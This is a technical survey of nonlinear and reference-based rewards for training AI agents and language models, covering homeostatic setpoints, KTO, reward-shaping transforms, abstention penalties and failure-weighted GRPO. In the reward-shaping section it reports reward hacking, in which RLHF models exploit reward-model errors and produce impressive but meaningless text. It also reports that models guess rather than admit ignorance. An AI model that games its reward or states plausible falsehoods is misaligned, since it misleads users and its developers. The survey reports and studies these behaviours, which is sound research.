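A concave function makes each extra unit less valuable, but under SFELLA more is still always better. This is wrong for goals such as watering a plant or heating a room, where too much is also bad. For these goals, the reward function can penalise deviation from a setpoint in either direction. The body regulates its temperature and blood sugar this way, through a process called homeostasis.

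Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used setpoints to explain what animals find rewarding. If hᵢ is the level of need i and hᵢ* is its setpoint, the animal's drive is

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m set the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. This is the second design above, since the curve applies to the levels and the reward is the change in the result.

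Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, so that with a single need D is the squared distance from the setpoint. An animal that is 5 units short of food has a drive of 25. Gaining one unit reduces the drive to 16, for a reward of 9, and losing one raises it to 36, for a reward of −11. When the animal is only 1 unit short, a unit of food earns a reward of 1, and the next unit earns −1 because the animal has then eaten too much. At 5 units short, the animal prefers a sure 2 units, worth 16, to an even chance of 4 units or none, worth 12 on average.

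Each need affects the value of meeting the others, unlike in SFELLA. If an animal is 2 units short of food and not thirsty, a unit of food lowers its drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same unit of food lowers its drive only from 9.85 to 9.06, for a reward of 0.79. The animal therefore drinks first. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

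#### Why discounting matters

Rewarding the change in D leads to the same best policy as penalising its level, but only if the agent discounts. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Because D₀ is fixed, maximising this return means minimising the discounted sum of future drives. With γ = 1, the return depends only on the first and last drive levels, so an animal whose drive goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and stays there gets the same total as one whose drive goes from 4 to 8, stays at 8 for a step and then falls to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first animal gets 3.8 and the second gets 2.48.

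This reward closely resembles potential-based shaping with −D as the potential. The shaping formula would give D₀ − γD₁ for the first step, and every policy would then have the same return. Keramati and Gutkin's version omits the γ, so it can serve as the agent's whole reward.

Keramati and Gutkin also asked whether an agent could learn to avoid fatal extremes without experiencing them. They simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit at a time. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. The agents' deviations therefore stayed limited, but at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 were fatal.

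Later agents, such as those in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), also earn reward by moving closer to their setpoints. Their bodies are vulnerable, so an agent that neglects its needs becomes less able to meet them. This gives it a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the shape of D.

### Whether agents learn to stop

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested standard algorithms on setpoints. The agents moved around a grid of 5 × 5 squares and collected food. In one version more food was always better, and in the others both too little and too much of a resource incurred a penalty. DQN and PPO trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, while the language model GPT-4o mini learned from its message history in a single trial. The table gives the average scores, using the best of three network designs for DQN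 and PPO:

| Task | Random moves | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without a limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a setpoint | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with setpoints | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but with a setpoint they did no better than random moves. The hand-written rules show that the task was feasible. Keeping the same map throughout training and testing raised DQN's best score with one setpoint only to −72.91. The total scores don't distinguish eating too much from eating too little, so they are weak evidence that the agents were maximising food.

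In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and recorded every choice. They told a language model the current level of a quantity and asked how much to consume, repeating this 100 times. Random changes also moved the level up or down. The model earned 1 for each unit it consumed, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from its setpoint, it received a penalty of 10 for every unit of deviation. They showed it the reward and penalty separately, along with the full history of its choices.

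Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which each had ten runs per task, mostly succeeded when they had to keep one quantity near a setpoint. With two independent quantities, both models often began well and then let one go far past its setpoint. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their setpoints for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second until its level was 227 units too high, while the first stayed within a few units. In another run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by 5 at a time, with short interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a step. It earned 325 for that consumption but received a penalty of about 110,000 because the level was almost 11,000 units too high.

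In another task, which had no setpoints, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and received a penalty if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gave everything to the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, 10 more units earned 0.94 on the first goal but would have earned 6.3 on the second, and the penalty for the imbalance was 460 per step. A hint that balancing was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent all failures.

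Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have copied the pattern of their earlier answers, which fits the steady increases of 5. They may also have defaulted to maximising when uncertain, or learned in training to add up goals linearly, which often makes it best to pursue one goal and neglect the rest. Linear addition cannot be the whole explanation, because the sum of the rewards the models saw was hugely negative in the runaway case, and a model that simply added them up would have stopped consuming.

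Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe examples of failure without reporting overall rates, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments put these rewards in the prompt as text and did not train the models on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose expect that training language models with concave functions would make balancing the goals the best strategy, but they have not tested this.

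## Language-model rewards measured from a reference

Developers train language models on curved rewards, though they usually apply the curve to a single score for each answer. After learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate good answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before RLHF.

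A designer can measure an answer against how likely the reference model was to give it, against the score of another answer, or against saying "I don't know".

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based a training method on prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and it has no separate reward model. The reward for answer y to prompt x is implied by the two models' probabilities:

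r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

If the model in training is twice as likely as the reference model to give an answer, r is 0.69, and if it is half as likely, r is −0.69. Training should raise r for good answers and lower it for bad ones.

The reference point, z₀, is the average r of the answers that the model in training would write itself. This average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one model has moved from another. Calculating it exactly would mean generating many answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of training examples. They pair every prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. The value of an answer is then

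v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers.

KTO differs from prospect theory in ways that matter for loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power curve with a sigmoid because the curve's exponent made training numerically unstable. The sigmoid has no kink, so it is equally steep just above and just below the reference point. The weights depend on an answer's label, not on which side of z₀ its reward falls. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion.

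The sigmoid also limits the influence of extreme examples. With β = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 away from z₀ has about 1/38 as much effect on training as one at z₀. This helps when some labels are wrong, since an answer labelled good may not be good if the model gives it a very low probability. But the model can also fail to learn from correctly labelled examples that are difficult.

#### Results and the choice of weights

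Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the same data in several ways and tested it on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
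| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, bad answers count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good answers count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Doubling the relative weight on bad answers lowered both scores but slightly improved a programming score. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest most tests reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that extra weight on bad examples may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

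Despite its advantage on other tests, KTO scored below DPO on a multilingual question-answering test. In another experiment, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's reference answers in 72.9 percent of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1 percent for the DPO model's.

Unequal weights also change how KTO treats disagreement. Suppose a share p of raters call an answer good and the rest call it bad. Training makes the answer more likely only if pλ_D exceeds (1 − p)λ_U. With λ = λ_U/λ_D, this means

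p > λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, training makes an answer more likely if a simple majority of raters approve of it. At λ = 2, the answer needs approval from two thirds of them, so training lowers the probability of an answer that only 60 percent like.

#### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a broader class they call human-aware losses. A training objective belongs to the class if it applies a non-decreasing function to the difference between an answer's log-ratio and a reference point. They prove that DPO, which uses the rejected answer as its reference point, and PPO's clipped objective both belong. The definition doesn't require losses to weigh more than gains, so membership is not evidence of loss aversion.

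In their tests, two members of the class matched or beat two non-members at every model size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that resemblance to human psychology explains the advantage.

#### When the reference is poor

A badly wrong z₀ can put useful examples where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the model learns little from them. In the table, fixing z₀ at zero lowered the score by about 4 points on each test.

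The reference model also matters. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it and treated every possible answer as equally likely, the GSM8K score dropped to 47.5, even with a weight chosen for this version, and the results became more sensitive to the weights.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapted the loss to continuous control tasks, with separate weights for safe and unsafe stretches of behaviour.

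#### Humanline

KTO leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it in *HUMANLINE*. They argue that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people think the model is to give them. They also prove that clipping, which PPO and related methods use to limit each update, is a special case of this distortion.

Their design makes two changes to an existing method. Every k steps, it replaces the reference model with the previous version of the model in training. It also limits the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

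Liu and colleagues tested the design on DPO, KTO and GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of a group. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own fresh answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of one trained on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, training on the fixed dataset worked as well as training on fresh answers, and for GRPO it was over six times faster. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model.

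Updating the reference too often can ruin training. In a mathematics experiment, updating it at every step made the rewards collapse. Updating it every 12 to 24 steps matched ordinary GRPO, even though the model generated new answers 64 times less often. The design also did much worse on data to which the starting model assigned very low probability.

These results support the two engineering changes more than the psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people distort the probabilities of text as they distort the probabilities of monetary outcomes. Humanline also adds no extra weight to losses.

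### Flattening rewards above a reference answer

The reward model in RLHF learns from comparisons. It gives each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Adding 100 to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. A designer who wants to apply a nonlinear function to the scores must first choose a reference answer.

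Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the reward

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. This is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used the probability itself, σ(r − r_ref). The table shows the slope of each curve, which is roughly what a small improvement in the score is worth:

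| Score relative to the reference | Plain score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| +4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the log-sigmoid resembles loss aversion, since it stays steep for losses and flattens for gains. The sigmoid, which KTO uses, flattens in both directions.

Flattening the gains helps because a reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Suppose an answer already scores 4 above the reference, and adding impressive but meaningless phrases would raise this to 8. With the plain score, this trick increases the reward by 4, as much as improving a bad answer from −4 to 0. With the log-sigmoid, the trick adds 0.018 and the real improvement adds 3.32, so the model is rewarded far more for improving its bad answers.

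Wang and colleagues give a similar example with two answers. People would prefer the first to the reference 99 percent of the time and the second 99.9 percent of the time. If the reference is already good, the difference between the two answers hardly matters. Yet at one setting of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, training on the plain score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01.

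#### Measurements

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. They judged the results with a larger reward model and another language model, neither of which had supplied the training reward. By both measures, the log-sigmoid beat the plain score at every distance from the starting model. It produced fewer very low scores and fewer suspiciously high ones. The plain-score models also relied more on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

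The transformation improved results only when it both subtracted a reference score and applied the curve. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected, because this baseline doesn't change which policy is best. Applying the curve with a fixed reference score of zero made the results worse.

Like the concave functions in the previous section, the curve also helps to balance several goals. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their plain scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead ranks the answers by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.81 for the balanced answer and about 0.45 for the other. This product is the chance that an answer beats the reference on both goals only if the two judgements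 are independent for that answer.

Fu and colleagues compared the two curves directly. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length. A model that learned nothing would score 50 percent:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to a band around its average | 0.0% |
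| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The plain score led to severe reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. One model, asked for help with slides about aerospace electronics, produced grand phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics". The log-sigmoid prevented most of the damage but left the model slightly worse than before training.

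This may be because the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a terrible answer can produce a huge negative reward. Fu and colleagues argue that extreme rewards make it hard for PPO to learn accurate value estimates. Keeping losses steep can therefore make training less stable. But bounding the reward was not enough, since clipping also failed, possibly because its limits rose with the average score.

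Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predictions of whether a response would beat the reference tracked the judge's verdicts up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, but became less reliable above that. This supports flattening the reward for high scores.

The comparison probably exaggerates the sigmoid's usual benefit. Fu and colleagues used a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found that a stronger one reduced reward hacking even with the plain score. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which does not learn value estimates. One Qwen model trained with GRPO finished with a win rate of about 84 percent using the plain score and 81 percent using the sigmoid. The sigmoid mainly kept a good model from deteriorating, and did little to improve the best version reached during training.

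#### Choosing the reference answer

If the reference score is far too low, nearly every answer is on the flat upper part of either curve, and the model stops improving too early. If the reference is far too high, most answers fall well below it. The log-sigmoid is almost straight there, so the model exploits errors as it would with the plain score, whereas the sigmoid is almost flat, so the model learns very little.

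Fu and colleagues tested a version of this problem with a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right. At the start of training, its slope was less than 1/600 of the ordinary sigmoid's. The model improved slowly at first, and reward hacking appeared after the scores had passed the steep part of the curve.

Wang and colleagues therefore chose a good answer that the model could realistically produce. For helpfulness, they generated 64 answers to each prompt with the starting model and estimated the score that 85 percent of answers fall below. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Fu and colleagues used ordinary answers from the starting model and found that one per prompt worked about as well as ten.

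### Abstention as the zero point

For factual questions, a designer can use "I don't know" as the reference answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected reward of

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is above zero only when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold is 75 percent with λ = 3 and 90 percent with λ = 9. This threshold has the same formula as the approval threshold in KTO, because in both cases bad outcomes count λ times as much as good ones.

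The zero point matters here even without loss aversion. If abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, guessing would always be at least as good as abstaining. But adding λ to all three rewards would change nothing, so penalising errors is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining.

#### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading encourages models to state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

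Some errors arise before reinforcement learning, because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate that depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who trains a model to score well on such tests therefore trains it to guess.

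Kalai and colleagues propose changing these benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, which is the value of λ that makes t the threshold for answering. (They give the penalty for a 75 percent target as 2, but the formula gives 3.) They concede that a single penalty treats a trivial error like a dangerous one. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm varies by use and user.

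#### TruthRL and the cost of abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with λ = 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. The table gives the average results on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
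|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without documents | −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without documents | 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
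| Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Setting the reward for abstaining to zero removed most of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points. For each right answer lost, the models gave 3.4 to 7.5 fewer wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

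Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, so not all of them were needless abstentions. R-Tuning, an older method that Wei and colleagues also tested, is a clearer example of needless abstention. They labelled a question "I don't know" if the model failed it 256 times, and trained the model to imitate these labels. Without documents, the Qwen model then got only 9.8 percent right and 11.3 percent wrong. TruthRL made about as many errors but gave almost twice as many right answers.

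A high penalty can also cause a hot stove effect, in which the model stops attempting a type of question and so cannot learn to do better at it.

#### Stating the target in the prompt

Each λ sets one threshold, so users with different needs would require different models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model to follow a target p stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, error rates hardly changed with the target. The 2026 paper attributes this failure mainly to a normalisation step in GRPO that usually hid the size of the penalty, and removes that step.

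This created a second problem, because λ = p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. A 99 percent target needs a penalty of 99, so a few errors at high targets could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high targets during training, until a right answer earned 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The expected reward for answering is then

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p,

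so the threshold is still p.

They tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. When the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent.

The model therefore responded to the target but fell short of it at the high end. With λ = 9, answers that are right 81 percent of the time earn an average of 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.90, so abstaining on every question would have scored better. The penalty sets how confident the model should be before it answers, but this works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

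#### When zero is in the wrong place

A reward of zero for abstaining assumes that leaving a question unanswered does no harm. If abstaining is worth a instead, the correct threshold is (λ + a)/(1 + λ). Suppose λ = 3 and getting no answer harms a user half as much as a right answer helps, so a = −0.5. The model should then answer whenever it is more than 62.5 percent likely to be right. A model trained with a zero reward for abstaining answers only above 75 percent, so it withholds answers that would have helped.

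Errors in grading move the threshold too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can be valid and still fail an exact match because the answer key omits it. If the grader marks a share e of right answers wrong, answering pays only when

q(1 − e) > λ/(1 + λ).

With e = 10 percent and λ = 3, the threshold rises from 75 to 83 percent. With λ = 9, it reaches 100 percent, so answering gains nothing even at full confidence. A designer who wants to penalise errors heavily therefore needs a very accurate grader.

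## Extra weight on failures and the stability of training

Many methods for training language models rescale the rewards before the update, which can completely cancel a penalty for wrong answers. When that happens, a designer who wants failures to count for more has to apply the weight later, to the advantages. Weighting the advantages also changes how varied the model's answers are and how long training stays stable.

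### How a loss weight can vanish

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

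Suppose a model gives six right answers and two wrong ones, and each right answer earns 1. The table shows what happens when the designer triples the penalty for a wrong answer:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| −3 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the penalty does not change the advantages, because the standardised values depend only on how many answers got each reward. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, write these values as √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of right answers.

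A third possible reward restores some of the penalty's effect. In a group with four right answers, two abstentions (reward 0) and two wrong answers, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 3 moves the advantage of abstaining from −0.30 to +0.15, so training makes abstention more likely instead of less. But the size of the penalty still has no effect in groups without an abstention, which is why the method that trained a model to follow a stated confidence target dropped this normalisation.

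A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When every answer is either right or wrong, raising the penalty still doesn't give failures more weight relative to successes. In the example, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 doubles both advantages, from 0.5 and −1.5 to 1 and −3. To change the balance, the designer has to multiply the negative advantages by a separate factor after subtracting the average.

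### Positive and negative gradient mass

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied this change by dividing every negative advantage by a number δ (unrelated to the prediction error, which shares the symbol). The loss-aversion coefficient is therefore λ = 1/δ, so δ = 0.5 makes failures count double.

They describe the balance in terms of gradient mass, the share of answers of one kind multiplied by the size of their advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share p of right answers, Dr. GRPO gives a right answer an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The positive and negative masses are both p(1 − p), so the upward and downward pushes balance on every question. Dividing the wrong answers' advantage by δ raises the negative mass to p(1 − p)/δ. Moving the baseline instead would tilt the balance by different amounts on easy and hard questions.

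The extra weight also changes what the model is learning to maximise. On average, pushing wrong answers down moves the model in the same direction as pushing right answers up, because a model that fails less often succeeds more often. The weight therefore changes the length of the average step on a question but not its direction. It multiplies the gradient of p by

(1 − p) + p/δ,

which is the slope of the objective

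p + ½(1/δ − 1)p².

With δ = 0.5, the objective is p + p²/2. An improvement then counts 1.9 times as much as under the plain objective on a question the model already solves 90 percent of the time, and 1.1 times as much on one it solves 10 percent of the time. Solving one question always and another never also gives a higher total (1.5) than solving both half the time (1.25). Extra weight on failures thus favours questions the model already does well on, because a rare failure there has the largest negative advantage. Unlike a penalty measured against abstaining, it does not make the model avoid uncertain answers.

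### Why the weight changes policy entropy

If δ leaves the average direction unchanged, it should mainly affect the speed of learning. But Decugis and colleagues found a much larger effect on policy entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, so the model became nearly certain of each next word, while extra weight on failures made entropy rise.

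Part of the reason is that right answers resemble one another. Decugis and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of right answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as its representations of wrong ones. Reinforcing successes therefore pushes the model repeatedly in the same few directions, while learning from failures pushes it in many different ones.

The other part comes from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises the others. If the model never picks a token, each failure slightly raises that token's score and each success slightly lowers it, in proportion to the token's probability.

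In the group with six right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. All eight advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on an unused token cancel. With δ = 0.5, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.5, and the sum over the group is also −1.5. A token with a probability of one in a million then gets an upward push of 0.0000015, which would not matter under ordinary gradient descent.

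Developers usually train language models with an optimiser called Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. A tiny gradient that always has the same sign therefore produces a step as large as any other. As a result, extra weight on failures raises the score of every unused token by about the same amount, however implausible the token is. Extra weight on successes has the opposite effect and lowers the probability of all these tokens.

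The trained models fit this account. In runs with extra weight on failures, the main change to the output layer, which scores the tokens, moved more than 99.9 percent of the vocabulary in the same direction, including Thai, Russian and Arabic text, although the training problems were about programming. The proof is exact only for a simplified Adam with no memory of past gradients, and it predicts the direction of the entropy change but not its size. It also assumes the model learns from its own fresh answers, while these runs used answers up to 30 updates old.

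Higher entropy is not necessarily useful. Across the training methods that Decugis and colleagues compared, models with higher entropy tended to produce less varied solutions. A model's entropy can rise because it occasionally chooses an implausible word, even if it finds no new way to solve a problem.

### Results and model size

Decugis and colleagues trained two models on about 25,000 programming problems. One was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which had first learned to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, and the other was CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. They tested the models on new programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and on competition mathematics (AIME), which was not part of the reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the 7-billion model as the percentage of problems solved in one attempt or in at least one of 100:

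| Training | Programming, 1 attempt | Programming, 100 attempts | AIME 2024, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Failures count double | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 |
| Extra weight on hard questions | 40.3 | 66.0 | 41.8 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 44.5 |

Doubling the weight on failures lowered both programming scores slightly and raised the mathematics score. The standard deviations on AIME were around 5 points, so the mathematics gain could be due to chance. On an older set of programming problems, the failure-weighted model scored 53.4 percent against 52.6 for Dr. GRPO, but took 40,000 steps to level off instead of 20,000.

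Decugis and colleagues put more weight on failures for the smaller model (δ of 0.3 or 0.5) than for the larger one (δ of 0.8). They argue that a small model's right answers rely on a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them speeds up the collapse, while extra weight on failures keeps the model exploring. In a larger model, they say, right answers are more varied and equal weights are safer. This is plausible, but their tables of final scores include a fixed failure weight only for the smaller model, so the evidence that size matters is mostly their choice of settings.

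The extra weight on failures also harmed the smaller model more. With δ = 0.3, about 97 percent of the change in its parameters was in the output layer, compared with less than 10 percent under Dr. GRPO. Such an update mostly raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens regardless of the question, so it carries little information about what separates right answers from wrong ones.

FADE, the method named in the title, therefore applies the weight only when entropy is low. It sets

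δ = 1 + H − H*,

limited to between 0.3 and 1, where H is the model's recent entropy and H* a target of about half the initial entropy. While entropy is at or above the target, failures get no extra weight. If entropy falls 0.4 below it, δ is 0.6 and failures count 1.67 times as much.

FADE also gives the most gradient mass to questions whose difficulty matches the model's current average. If the model solves 30 percent of questions overall, it learns most from those it solves 30 percent of the time. This difficulty weighting accounts for most of the improvement over Dr. GRPO, since a fixed weight on hard questions, with no extra weight on failures, scored almost as well. But when Decugis and colleagues removed the changing δ, entropy collapsed, so the failure weight was useful as a correction.

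It is less clear that a concentrated update does harm. In a FADE run with a higher entropy target, 73 percent of the change was in the output layer, yet the run had the best first-attempt score on AIME 2025, at 31.3 percent compared with 24.6 percent for Dr. GRPO.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, took the weight on failures to its limit. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers, each with a reward of 1, and another only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. They had to switch off the usual normalisation, since a group with a single reward value has advantages of zero. A further version used both kinds of answer but multiplied the reward for right ones by 0.1, so failures counted ten times as much. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems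 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt or in at least one of 256:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Failures count ten times as much | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

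Training only with penalties for wrong answers improved the model's first-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing the number of problems it could solve in many attempts. When given many attempts, the model trained only on right answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The MATH results are stronger evidence than the AIME 2025 results, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the last two rows differ by one problem in the final column.

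Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose the model picks a token with a probability of 0.5, and two alternatives have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If the answer is wrong, the scores of the three tokens change in proportion to −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so the model shifts towards the alternatives that already had higher probabilities. If the answer is right, the signs reverse, and alternatives that might also have led to a right answer become less likely.

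A penalty also has little effect on tokens the model is nearly sure of. At a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.0099, so penalizing a wrong answer does not make the model unlearn ordinary grammar. Once the model no longer makes a mistake, the penalty for that mistake has no further effect.

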